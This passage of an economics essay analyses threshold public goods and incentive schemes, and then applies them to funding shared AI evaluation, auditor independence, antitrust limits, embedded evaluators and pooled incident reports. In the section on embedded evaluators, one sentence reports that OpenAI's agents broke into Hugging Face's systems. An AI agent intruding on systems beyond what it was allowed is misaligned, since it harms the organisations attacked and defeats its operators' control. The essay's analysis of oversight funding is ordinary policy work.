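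Offering a bonus can also signal a project's quality to contributors, because an organizer is more likely to have to pay bonuses if the project is weak. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, argue that organizers with strong projects are more willing to take this risk, so the offer attracts investors. A bonus paid for by an outside sponsor would be a weaker signal, since the organizer would have less to lose.

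Some people may pledge only to collect the bonus. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *the economics of the asteroid deflection problem*, warns that such people will be upset if the campaign succeeds and they have to pay, and might try to sabotage it. With a 20 percent bonus, someone who doesn't care about the good can expect to gain by pledging only if they think the chance of success is below one in six. Their pledge also brings the campaign closer to its target, which makes the bonus less likely.

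Sabotage is a greater danger when the contract requires every developer to sign. A developer that values the facility at less than $3 million would refuse if it expected the other four to sign, and the organizer would then owe bonuses to all four. Before requiring unanimity, the organizer needs to be confident that the facility is worth the price to every developer.

### Penalties instead of bonuses

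In *Preplay Losing Contracts*, Fligler (2026) proposes a device that needs no sponsor. Before playing, each player can sign a contract to give up something if they don't cooperate. The penalty is slightly larger than the most a player could gain by defecting, so cooperation becomes the best choice for everyone who has signed. If everyone cooperates, nobody loses anything. Fligler develops the idea for the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, and extends it to certain public goods games.

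If a facility needs all five payments, a developer can gain at most $3 million by withholding its own, which is the money it saves when someone else has already caused the project to fail. A penalty of slightly more than $3 million would therefore make every signatory pay.

Fligler writes that signing is strictly dominant if the contract takes effect only when everyone signs. But if another developer refuses, the contract lapses and signing makes no difference, so a developer that expects a refusal has no particular reason to sign. Tabarrok found the same weakness in the mayor's offer to the town, and a small bonus for those who signed would correct it.

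## How strategic contributors respond to subsidies

To design the cheapest targeted subsidies, a sponsor has to know how much each contributor values the good. In practice, the sponsor would have to ask them, and contributors would realise that their answers affect their subsidies.

In the four-developer example with rising increments, the targeted payments of 0.7 to A, 0.4 to B and 0.1 to C were based on the good being worth 3 to each developer. Suppose it is really worth 12 to A. A would then contribute without a subsidy even if nobody else did, because its contribution costs 1 and is worth 1.2 to A. If A claims that the good is worth only 3, the sponsor wastes 0.7, because paying B and C a total of 0.5 would have been enough.

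### Understating the value of the good

The same temptation arises when contributors divide a cost among themselves. Suppose a facility for five developers costs $25 million. It is worth either $10 million or $2 million to each developer, with equal probability, and only that developer knows which. The facility is worth building if at least two developers value it at $10 million, which happens 81 percent of the time.

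The organiser could build it whenever at least two developers report a high value, charge $2 million to each developer that reports a low value, and split the remaining cost among the rest. A high-value developer would then expect to gain about $2.6 million by telling the truth and $5.5 million by claiming a low value, so it would lie.

The organiser can remove this temptation by requiring at least three high reports. A false report is then more likely to stop the project, and a high-value developer gains $2.5 million on average whether or not it lies. But the facility now opens only half the time. No other scheme can do better if it has to pay for itself and every developer must be willing to join. The prospects are much worse in larger groups with the same cost per developer.

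| Developers | Chance that the facility is worth its cost | Highest achievable chance of building it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 50% |
| 20 | 87% | 11% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.02% |

A low-value developer will pay at most $2 million, and a high-value developer can claim to be low-value. The high-value developer will pay more only if a low report would reduce the chance of getting the facility. The organiser can raise $5 million per developer only if a single low report cuts that chance by more than half. This is possible in a group of five, but in a group of 100 one report almost never affects whether the facility is built, unless the organiser makes the conditions for building so strict that they are hardly ever met.

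Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, prove the general result for yes-or-no decisions that everyone must agree to, where each person privately knows how much they would gain or lose. If these values are independent, then under very mild conditions the probability that the group efficiently decides to go ahead approaches zero as the group grows. They also give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that going ahead is efficient. Their result contradicts the Coase theorem's prediction that bargaining always leads to the efficient outcome.

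### When large groups can still succeed

The cost per person matters a great deal. *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants* (Hellwig, 2003) shows that when a good's cost doesn't depend on the number of participants, the amount provided approaches the efficient level as the group grows, as long as that level is bounded. If the facility cost $25 million regardless of how many developers used it, thirteen of them could cover it by paying $2 million each, and nobody would need to know how much each developer valued it.

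A uniform subsidy can have the same effect. If the facility costs $5 million per developer and a sponsor covers $3 million of each share, every developer can pay the remaining $2 million and none gains by misreporting how much it values the facility. When a sponsor instead bases targeted payments on reported values, developers can increase their subsidy by misreporting. But a uniform subsidy is expensive, and this one would fund the facility even if every developer valued it at only $2 million.

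Excluding developers who don't pay also helps. Suppose the cost is $4 million per developer and the organiser charges each user $9 million. In a large group, about half the developers would pay, which would raise $4.5 million per developer. Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, shows that a fixed fee like this does almost as well in a large group as the best voluntary, self-financing scheme, and gives contributors no reason to lie about how much they value the good. However, the fee shuts out low-value developers even though admitting them would cost nothing. Norman also notes that an organiser can sometimes achieve the efficient outcome without exclusion if people's values are correlated, as they might be among developers that face similar risks.

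Private costs create similar problems in yes-or-no threshold games. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, study groups of n people in which at least m must contribute and each person knows only their own cost. As n grows, success becomes almost certain if m grows more slowly than n^(2/3), and almost impossible if m grows faster. For example, if n grows eightfold, m has to grow less than fourfold for success to become almost certain.

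One simple defence that has been proposed is a volunteer-based organisation. Suppose an event needs three of ten people to give up an afternoon. The event is worth 0.5 to each person, and each person's cost of giving up the afternoon is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. If they decide separately and all follow the same rule, nobody volunteers in equilibrium. Drawing three names at random doesn't solve this, because anyone chosen whose cost is above 0.5 would refuse.

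A volunteer-based organisation first asks who is willing. If fewer than three people volunteer, it cancels the event and nobody gives up an afternoon. Otherwise it chooses three volunteers at random, and each will turn up because the event can't happen without them. In this example, people volunteer if their cost is below about 0.26, and the event takes place about half the time. Battaglini and Palfrey find that such organisations can be effective even in groups of thousands, but can't make extremely large groups succeed if the threshold grows too quickly.

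### Private values and an uncertain threshold

Barbieri and Malueg study a game with refunds in which values are private, the threshold is uncertain, and players can give any amount. In one example, two players' values for the good are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. In the only equilibrium, each player subtracts about 0.17, the amount they expect the other to give, from their own value and contributes half of what is left. Someone who values the good at 1 therefore offers only 0.41. The good is worth its cost half the time, but the players provide it only 17 percent of the time.

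Barbieri and Malueg conclude that free riding does more harm than private information in their model. If both players were known to value the good at 0.5, each would give about 0.167, slightly less than the average of 0.172 when values are private. This conclusion is compatible with Mailath and Postlewaite's result, which concerns what the best-designed voluntary scheme can achieve in a large group. Barbieri and Malueg's players make separate offers, and in theory a better scheme could help them even if their values remained private.

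### Token contributions

If a sponsor rewards developers for contributing early but doesn't check how much they contribute, the developers have reason to give as little as possible. In the queue of developers with rising increments, A might collect its reward of 0.7 for a small fraction of a normal contribution. If B could see how little A had given, it would have little more reason to contribute than if it were first. If B couldn't see this, it might contribute in the mistaken belief that A had made a full contribution.

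A sponsor can set a minimum contribution, but the right amount is hard to find. In one case Barbieri and Malueg consider, two players must each give either a fixed amount or nothing. The average contribution is highest when the fixed amount is 0.41, at about 0.17 per player, which is the same as when players choose freely. At 0.1, the average is 0.08, because players who value the good highly can't give more. At 0.8, it is 0.09, because players usually give nothing.

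These figures apply when there is no reward for contributing. A sponsor who offers one could reduce the problem by making the reward proportional to the contribution and paying it only after receiving the money or staff time.

### Waiting for a better offer

A sponsor that can't tell which developers are keen to join a project could find out by offering a small subsidy at first and a larger one later. Suppose joining costs $3 million and is worth $10 million to a keen developer and $2 million to a reluctant one, and joining a year later reduces either value by 20 percent. Paying both developers $1 million to join now would cost the sponsor $2 million, half of which would go to a developer that would have joined anyway.

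If the sponsor instead offers nothing this year and $1.4 million to each developer that joins next year, the keen developer joins now, because it gains $7 million by doing so and would gain only $6.4 million by waiting. The reluctant developer joins next year, so the sponsor spends only $1.4 million. But if the project were worth only $5 million to the keen developer, it would gain $2 million by joining now and $2.4 million by waiting. Both developers would then join next year, and the sponsor would spend $2.8 million.

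Langer and Lemoine (2022), in *Designing Dynamic Subsidies to Spur Adoption of New Technologies*, analyse whether a subsidy should rise or fall over time. A rising subsidy avoids overpaying the keenest adopters, while a falling one takes advantage of technological progress, which reduces the help later adopters need. Using estimates of household demand for solar panels in California, they find that the efficient subsidy rises and that government spending is five times as high when households look ahead.

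People may give little weight to the future, which would make them less likely to wait for a larger subsidy. *Subsidies and Myopia in Technology Adoption* examines a generous programme that subsidised the electricity from solar panels, and finds that households significantly undervalued the future benefits. Companies that plan their budgets years ahead might behave differently.

The targeted scheme for four identical developers pays the first contributor most and the last nothing. Langer and Lemoine favour the opposite pattern for solar panels, and their result is the strongest argument against early-contributor incentives. The patterns differ because a household's panels work whether or not its neighbours install any, so a keen household may go first without a subsidy. With rising increments, a developer that expects nobody else to contribute won't go first, and a larger reward for later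 contributors would give it another reason to wait.

Early payments make most sense when the developers are similarly keen to contribute, each contribution makes the next more worthwhile, and nobody would start alone. Later or rising payments are better when some developers would contribute anyway and losses from delay discourage them from waiting. If costs are falling quickly, the sponsor may do better to postpone the project than to subsidise it now.

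Sometimes the best scheme lies between the two. When the good is worth 12 to A and 3 to each of the others, the cheapest payments that guarantee all four contributions are 0 to A, 0.4 to B, 0.1 to C and 0 to D. The sponsor doesn't need to pay A, the first contributor, but still needs to encourage B, the second.

A developer can also hold out after others have contributed. Suppose all four contributions are necessary and the sponsor has already paid A, B and C to contribute. D would gain 2 by joining without payment, but it may refuse if it expects the sponsor to offer more to save the project. A closing date helps only if D believes the sponsor would let the project fail. The sponsor could make this more believable by promising A, B and C any increase it later offers D, so that paying D an extra 1 would cost the sponsor 4.

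### Payment without added effect

A subsidy has no added effect if the recipient would have contributed the same amount without it. The sponsor could ask developers for evidence of what they had planned to contribute, such as budgets approved before the subsidy was announced, or pay only for contributions above what each developer already makes. But if developers expect such a rule, they may cut their contributions beforehand to lower the baseline.

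When a sponsor contributes its own money to the good, others may give less. In Barbieri and Malueg's model, each additional dollar from outside reduces the players' total expected contributions by less than n/(n + 1) dollars, where n is the number of players. This limit is about 67 cents with two players and 83 cents with five. In the two-player example, the first small amount of outside money reduces contributions by about 59 cents per dollar. The sponsor's money still makes the good more likely to be provided, but by much less than if the players' contributions stayed the same.

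### Side agreements

The four developers with rising increments might coordinate their answers to the sponsor, each claiming that it won't go first without a large payment. The sponsor might not be able to tell whether they were sincere. But if the developers can enforce an agreement to hold out, they can also enforce one to contribute, and would then need no subsidy. The sponsor could therefore first offer an agreement with a minimum of four members, and consider a subsidy only if that fails.

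Preventing groups from manipulating a scheme can mean giving up useful information. Bierbrauer and Hellwig study large populations in which coalitions can block a decision. They find that a scheme these coalitions can't block can depend on how many people support the good, but not on how strongly they feel, which gives a justification for voting. For the $25 million facility, the five developers could vote and then share the cost equally. If three valued the facility at $10 million each and the other two at $2 million each, the majority would approve it, but the other two would each lose $3 million. Those two would refuse to take part unless someone compensated them or forced them to pay.

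### Rivalry between contributors

A developer may also oppose a good that benefits it but helps its competitors more. For example, a shared testing facility might help smaller developers catch up with the leader.

Suppose A is the leader in the four-developer example with rising increments. Provision still brings A a direct benefit of 3, but its competitors' gains reduce its payoff by 1.5, so the good is worth only 1.5 to A. Even if A is certain that the other three will contribute, its own contribution is worth only 0.6 to it and costs 1, so it needs a subsidy of at least 0.4.

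| Subsidy needed for all four to contribute | Without rivalry | With rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Each expects the others to contribute, targeted | 0 | 0.4 |
| Each expects the others to contribute, uniform | 0 | 1.6 |
| Guaranteed participation, targeted | 1.2 | 1.35 |
| Guaranteed participation, uniform | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The cheapest guarantee puts A first and pays 0.85 to A, 0.4 to B and 0.1 to C. The uniform guarantee still costs 2.8, because a payment of 0.7 each is enough to make B, C and D contribute whatever A does, and once they contribute, 0.7 is more than enough for A.

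Stronger rivalry would make A's participation much more expensive for the sponsor. If A lost 4 from its competitors' gains, it would be better off without the good. The sponsor would have to pay A 1.4 to contribute, because contributing would harm A most when the other three had already contributed. The targeted guarantee would then cost 1.9. The sponsor could instead leave A out and secure the other three contributions for 1.2, with a 60 percent chance of provision.

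Rivalry can also encourage developers to join. If the facility served only its contributors, a developer that stayed out would fall behind those that joined. If the facility were open to everyone, the sponsor could limit the leader's loss by funding services that all developers value about equally. But developers may seek larger subsidies by exaggerating their fear of helping competitors, and this fear is harder to verify than the cost of a contribution.

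## Pooled infrastructure for evaluating AI models

The hypothetical testing facility in the earlier examples is useless until enough developers have paid for it. Real evaluation depends on computing, staff, tests and access to models, which different organisations supply and pay for. Some of these resources are useless below a minimum amount, while others become a little more useful with every contribution.

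### What organisations share now

The leading developers pool money mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded in 2023. Member firms fund its work through fees and have representatives on its board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. The Forum's *Membership* listed six members in mid-2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. New members must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and must help fund the Forum for at least three years.

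The Forum also runs a research fund, which began in October 2023 and has received more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as donors, along with three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. In December 2025, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who shared more than $5 million. One of them, SecureBio, is testing whether AI agents can do tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects, so the fund looks more like a one-time collection than a continuing source of funding.

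A larger pool supports alignment research rather than evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set up the Alignment Project, which has over £27 million, including money from OpenAI (Business Today, 2026). *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the other backers. Competing companies have therefore already paid into a government-created fund.

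Governments share testing work too. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of AI safety institutes. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone could download that model, so the institutes didn't need Meta's permission to examine it. The British institute had released Inspect, free software for writing and running evaluations, in May 2024.

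Developers can also test each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own evaluations on the other's public models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that this left out unreleased models, which evaluators would need to see for their findings to affect a release.

### Which parts need a minimum amount

Secure computing comes closest to being a threshold good. A facility that hosts models itself needs enough memory to run the largest one and enough security for developers to trust it with the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A facility with only half the memory or half the security it needs would be of very little use. Evaluators can do without such a facility by testing models on the developer's own computers, but the developer may then be able to see the tests. A system that hides the tests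 from the developer and the weights from the evaluator would also need a lot of engineering before anyone could use it.

The minimum for staff is lower. A team needs someone who understands each danger it tests for, but different organisations can cover different dangers, and each can do useful work without the others. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) listed six outside evaluators as of September 2023. For example, Apollo Research worked on deception, and the RAND Corporation worked on biological and cyber risks.

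Additional test runs usually bring diminishing returns. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault that appears once in every 1,000 long test runs. The first 1,000 runs have about a 63 percent chance of finding it. Another 1,000 raise the chance to 86 percent, and a third 1,000 to 95 percent. If finding the fault is worth $10 million to each of the five developers and every 1,000 runs cost $3 million, a single developer would pay for the first batch on its own. No developer would pay for the second batch on its own, because that batch is worth only $2.3 million to each developer, although it is worth $11.6 million to all five together.

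Each developer that gives evaluators access to its model can add more value than the one before, because its model can be compared with that of every developer already taking part. Two developers allow one pairwise comparison, three allow three, and four allow six. Agreed test methods also become more useful as more developers adopt them.

Testing software has almost no threshold in the number of contributors, because one capable organisation can write it and everyone else can copy it, as happened with Inspect. The infrastructure as a whole is therefore not a threshold good, although some parts of it are.

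### Why the minimum is uncertain

More capable models can do longer and more varied tasks, so tests that were hard for last year's models may reveal little about this year's. Evaluators can't know in advance how much extra computing or expertise they will need to test the next models. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that a model lacks one, so experts can disagree about how much testing is enough.

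The group of models that need testing keeps changing. The Frontier Model Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A facility designed to test today's frontier models could meet its original target and still be unable to test the frontier models that exist when it opens.

The uncertainty grows quickly with the length of the commitment. Suppose a testing programme needs $9 million this year, or three payments of $3 million, and the cost grows by 0 to 50 percent a year. Next year it will need three, four or five payments. In the earlier example, that range was still narrow enough for all five developers to pay.

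In three years the programme could need from three to 11 payments. If those nine possibilities are equally likely, no payment is worth making unless the programme's value to each developer has risen from $10 million to at least $27 million, and even then five payments might not be enough. Developers could keep the range narrow by committing for one year at a time, but evaluators can't easily hire staff or build secure facilities on one-year promises. The Forum's three-year minimum provides more security but requires members to commit before they know what the work will require.

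### One government or a members' club

A government that can afford the whole infrastructure doesn't need to persuade anyone else to contribute money. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI institute an initial £100 million in 2023, about ten times what the AI Safety Fund has received. One government may well be enough to fund software and published test methods.

Relying on one government is riskier for services that have to continue. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. In July 2026, Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported that CAISI's head had resigned after three months. A government also can't secure access to unreleased models just by spending money, because developers can refuse unless the law compels them to cooperate.

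The other option is to limit the benefits to members. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how the German inspection bodies known as TÜV began this way. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Boiler owners who stayed out went without the association's inspections and insurance, so they had a reason to join and pay its fees.

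An AI testing club could reserve its services for paying members. A certificate that customers or insurers value would give developers a reason to join. But the club would protect the public poorly if the developer with the most dangerous model stayed out. It would be better to test non-payers' models anyway and deny them the certificate or a vote on the rules.

### Plans for a joint body

Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium that would include AI developers and outside evaluators. They argued that existing evaluators were too few and too similar, faced perverse incentives, and spread their effort badly, for example by concentrating on extreme dangers and neglecting other harms to society. The consortium would decide which evaluations mattered most, delegate them and accredit evaluators.

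A central consortium would also reduce the number of relationships that each organisation has to maintain. If five developers, six evaluators and four regulators each deal directly with every organisation in the other two groups, they need 74 relationships in total. If they all deal with the consortium instead, they need 15. With only one developer, one evaluator and one regulator, they would need three either way. The consortium is therefore most useful to its members when many others have joined, which makes it hard to start.

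Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan something similar without the international membership. They hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to people familiar with the plan cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already confirmed it was working with the other two. They are modeling the authority on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

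The authority would support outside testing before release and certify auditors. Its founders have not decided whether it would also run tests itself. According to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, some of them doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex testing and want to supplement its work. The first round of evaluations would probably not cover Meta and many developers of open models. Critics fear that the authority's standards could become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open models.

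Three companies may be enough to write a standard, but others must adopt it for it to become universal. A standard that suits the three founders could raise the cost of joining for everyone else. A sponsor that subsidised only the founders would be paying the companies with the strongest reasons to go ahead without a subsidy.

### When developers pay their evaluators

An evaluator that depends on a developer for money has reason to avoid upsetting that developer. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud there. Evaluators may also own shares in a developer they once worked for, or hope to work for one later.

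Refusing payment only partly removes an evaluator's dependence on developers. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, has said that it doesn't take payment from developers for evaluations, but some have given it free model access and computing credits. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to work could lose that permission by writing a harsh report.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest contributions of 0.05 percent of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. Even the lowest contribution would roughly equal the total the AI Safety Fund has collected. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies after a set period.

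Pooling protects assessors only if developers find it harder to leave the fund than to change auditors, for example because their contributions are binding for several years. Suppose an assessor gets a fifth of its income from each of five developers. If one developer drops it after a critical report, it loses 20 percent of its income. If the developers instead contribute equally to a fund, an offended one can leave and take 20 percent of the fund with it, so the average assessor could lose just as much.

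A developer whose contribution is pivotal has the strongest reason to contribute but also the most power over the fund. A reserve large enough to replace a departing member's contribution would protect the assessors, but it would also weaken the incentive to contribute by making each contribution less likely to be pivotal.

Independent management matters too, because all the contributors might prefer lenient assessors. The AI Safety Fund has become less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran it at first, but announced its own closure in June 2025. The Forum, whose board consists of representatives of its members, now runs the fund itself.

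Contributions set as a percentage of spending would grow with the industry. But companies would have to report how much of their capital spending goes on general-purpose AI, and a company that also builds data centres for other customers could understate that share to reduce its bill. The fund would need either audited figures or a simpler base. Total capital spending would be simpler, but it would overcharge companies with large cloud businesses.

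### Antitrust law

Competitors that cooperate on safety risk breaking laws meant to stop them from cooperating on prices or output. Felstead explains that American courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

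Joint testing would probably be legal under antitrust law's rule of reason. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 applies that rule to contracts for joint research and testing. Partners that notify the government can also limit any damages to the actual harm, instead of three times that amount.

Agreeing to act on test results is legally riskier for developers than sharing a testing facility. If several developers agreed to stop work whenever one of their models failed a test, a court might consider the agreement an illegal restriction of output. Felstead thinks that a common auditor using objective tests would strengthen the case for judging the agreement under the rule of reason, but would not remove the risk. A legal requirement to pause would avoid the problem, because companies that obey it are not making a private agreement.

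Under guidelines for cooperation between competitors that the government withdrew in December 2024, the agencies presumed that a collaboration was lawful if its members had no more than 20 percent of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could compete with it. Felstead notes that neither test would have helped frontier developers much. A contract that requires every leading developer to join makes each one pivotal, but it would also bring in most of the market and leave few independent rivals.

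Felstead suggests new guidelines that protect safety research, a narrow legal exception for safety pauses, and a request for the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. These measures would lower the cost of contributing for every developer, much as a uniform subsidy does, and would cost the government very little. However, official guidance couldn't prevent lawsuits by states or private parties.

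Legal uncertainty has not stopped the Frontier Model Forum, the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, or the plan for a standards authority. It may have limited how closely developers cooperate, but they also have commercial reasons to keep unreleased models to themselves.

### Embedded evaluators as an early commitment

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged to match the commitment. This looks like an early contribution that drew in another without a subsidy.

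If one developer hosts evaluators, a second has reason to follow if it would gain more by doing so than by refusing. Suppose two developers would each gain $2 million if both hosted evaluators. If only one does, it loses $1 million, while its rival gains $3 million in business because the rival can release models faster. The rival then does better by refusing. But if refusing also costs the rival more than $1 million in lost trust, it does better to follow, and the first developer can safely go ahead if it expects this.

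OpenAI may have felt that pressure. It also had its own reasons to act, since its agents had broken into the systems of the software company Hugging Face in July. We can't tell from a single case how much Anthropic's promise contributed. Neither company gave up much by making its promise, because the real burden comes when evaluators see unreleased models and can report what they find.

Later commitments have been broader but less demanding. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI were among ten companies that signed the Paris call for AI safety and security and agreed to allow some independent testing, a much smaller concession than giving outsiders a permanent place inside the company. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta had not signed and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

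A developer may also hesitate to host evaluators if it expects them to become witnesses against it. The Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies, plans to compel testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. Rules on what evaluators must disclose, and to whom, would let both sides judge the risk of such testimony beforehand.

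### Audits by agreement and by law

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities, set up an internal verification team, use an independent external auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. AI Central objects that the companies already do most of this and that the text named no auditors, deadlines or penalties.

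According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies have since agreed to set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and want the independent committee that will assess compliance to meet by 31 January 2027. Deadlines make a broken promise easier to notice, but they don't penalize the company that breaks it.

A law can impose that cost. In the example of the two developers, a fine of slightly more than $1 million for refusing to host evaluators would make hosting the better choice whatever the other developer did. If both complied, neither would pay the fine. Subsidies with the same effect would cost the sponsor about $2 million, assuming that refusal didn't damage a developer's reputation.

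American states have begun to consider legislation on AI audits, including SB 315 in Illinois and AB 1405 in California. Mandatory audits can replace subsidies for participation, because they give every developer a reason to comply and reassure each that its competitors face the same burden. Developers still bear the cost, which is harder on small companies than on large ones. AI Central makes a similar complaint about the accord, whose signatories already have the staff and procedures that smaller rivals would need to build.

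A mandate leaves open who chooses the auditor. If each developer hires its own, the law increases demand for auditors, but they still have an incentive to please the client. Combining a mandate with the fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose would address both problems. Developers would have to undergo and pay for audits, and the fund would select the auditor.

A mandate also can't quickly increase the number of qualified auditors. If there are too few, developers will compete for them and fees will rise. Public money would then do more good if spent on training evaluators and building secure facilities than on subsidising audits the law already requires.

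### Matching incentives to the parts

| Part | Suitable incentive |
|---|---|
| Testing software | A grant to one capable organisation |
| Secure computing | Binding pledges with a minimum total and a refund bonus |
| Staff and repeated testing | Equal subsidies or compulsory contributions |
| Access to unreleased models | Targeted support for early hosts, or a legal requirement |
| Outside audits | A legal requirement, with a common fund choosing the auditor |

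Binding price quotes for secure computing would give the pledges and the refund bonus a known target. The contract should also cover upgrades for a limited period, after which the members can agree on a new target.

Staff and repeated testing cost money every year, and a refund doesn't help once the evaluators have done their work. Targeting would also save little in the fault-finding example because the increments fall. A sponsor would have to pay three developers about $2.1 million each to secure three batches of 1,000 runs.

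The case for rewarding early contributors is strongest for developers who give evaluators access to their models, because each new participant can make the comparisons more useful to the rest. A sponsor could cover what the first developers to host evaluators spend on secure offices, staff time and legal advice. The sponsor should pay only once evaluators have the access they need, since a developer could otherwise collect the money for letting them test a model that is already public.

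## Shared data on AI incidents

Evaluators look for dangerous faults before a model's release, but some faults are discovered only when people use the model or when a test goes wrong. Shared incident data are reports of such failures, and of near misses, that several organisations put into a common store. Running a store costs far less than building a secure testing facility, and the main difficulty is persuading companies to report their own mistakes.

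### How many reports reveal a pattern

Suppose one in every 1,000 incident reports describes a particular hidden failure, and analysts need to see it three times before they recognise a pattern. If m is the expected number of cases in the pool and cases occur independently, the chance of seeing at least three is

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2).

The chance that a pool contains at least three cases reaches 95 percent when the average number of cases, m, is about 6.3, which takes about 6,300 reports. A pool of 3,000 reports would contain three cases on average but has only a 58 percent chance of containing at least three. A pool of 1,000 has an 8 percent chance.

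Nobody knows how often an unnoticed failure occurs. If the rate is between 1 in 500 and 1 in 2,000, the number of reports needed is between about 3,150 and 12,600. A pool of 6,300 reports would almost certainly reveal the failure at the higher rate, but would have only a 61 percent chance of doing so at the lower rate. If analysts recognise only half the cases because companies describe the same failure in different terms, they need twice as many reports. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls a clear classification of incidents a prerequisite for nearly all other work on sharing.

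Suppose five developers each hold 1,260 reports, and a shared centre would warn all five if it found the pattern. The warning would be worth $10 million to each developer, and contributing reports would cost each one $2 million in staff time, legal risk and embarrassment. In the table, "known rate" means a rate of 1 in 1,000, and "uncertain rate" means that rates of 1 in 500, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 are equally likely.

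| Developers sharing | Known rate: chance of a warning | Known rate: worth of the latest contribution, $ million | Uncertain rate: chance of a warning | Uncertain rate: worth of the latest contribution, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 1.3 | 21% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 46% | 3.3 | 49% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 73% | 2.7 | 67% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 88% | 1.5 | 78% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.7 | 85% | 0.7 |

When the failure's rate is known, no developer will share alone, but once one has shared, two more gain by joining. Paying one developer about $0.7 million therefore gets three to share. When the rate is uncertain, so is the threshold, and the first developer has just enough reason to share without payment, because the failure might be so common that that developer's reports alone would reveal it. But the third contribution is no longer worth its cost, so only two developers share.

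Either way, the increments eventually fall, so securing all five contributions would take about $1.3 million for each developer. If the rate is known, going from three contributors to five is worth $11 million to the group and costs the two extra developers $4 million, but neither would contribute unprompted.

Real pools can take a long time to reach such numbers. The Air Charter Safety Foundation collects reports from American aircraft operators. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) counted 1,072 reports from 292 members in the first half of 2025. At that pace, collecting 6,300 would take about three years. Approaches to an airport may stay the same for that long, but AI models change faster, and Gekker and colleagues point out that a vulnerability discovered today may be irrelevant within months.

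Small pools also limit what analysts can conclude. ACSF's *ASAP MID YEAR SAFETY REVIEW* (2026) treats trends as statistically reliable in its two largest categories, altitude deviations and close encounters with other traffic, which together receive hundreds of reports a year. The review describes the data as good for showing where risk is concentrated but not for measuring how much risk has changed. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, and ACSF couldn't tell how much of the fall came from better weather, safer flying or less reporting.

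### When one report is enough

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. As NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

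The counting model fails when a single detailed account of a severe failure, with a cause that others can check for, is all that anyone needs. The threshold is then one contribution, and only the company that had the near miss can make it. Unlike players in most threshold games, that company can't leave the job to others. But it has already learned the lesson, so it gains little by telling its competitors.

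### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

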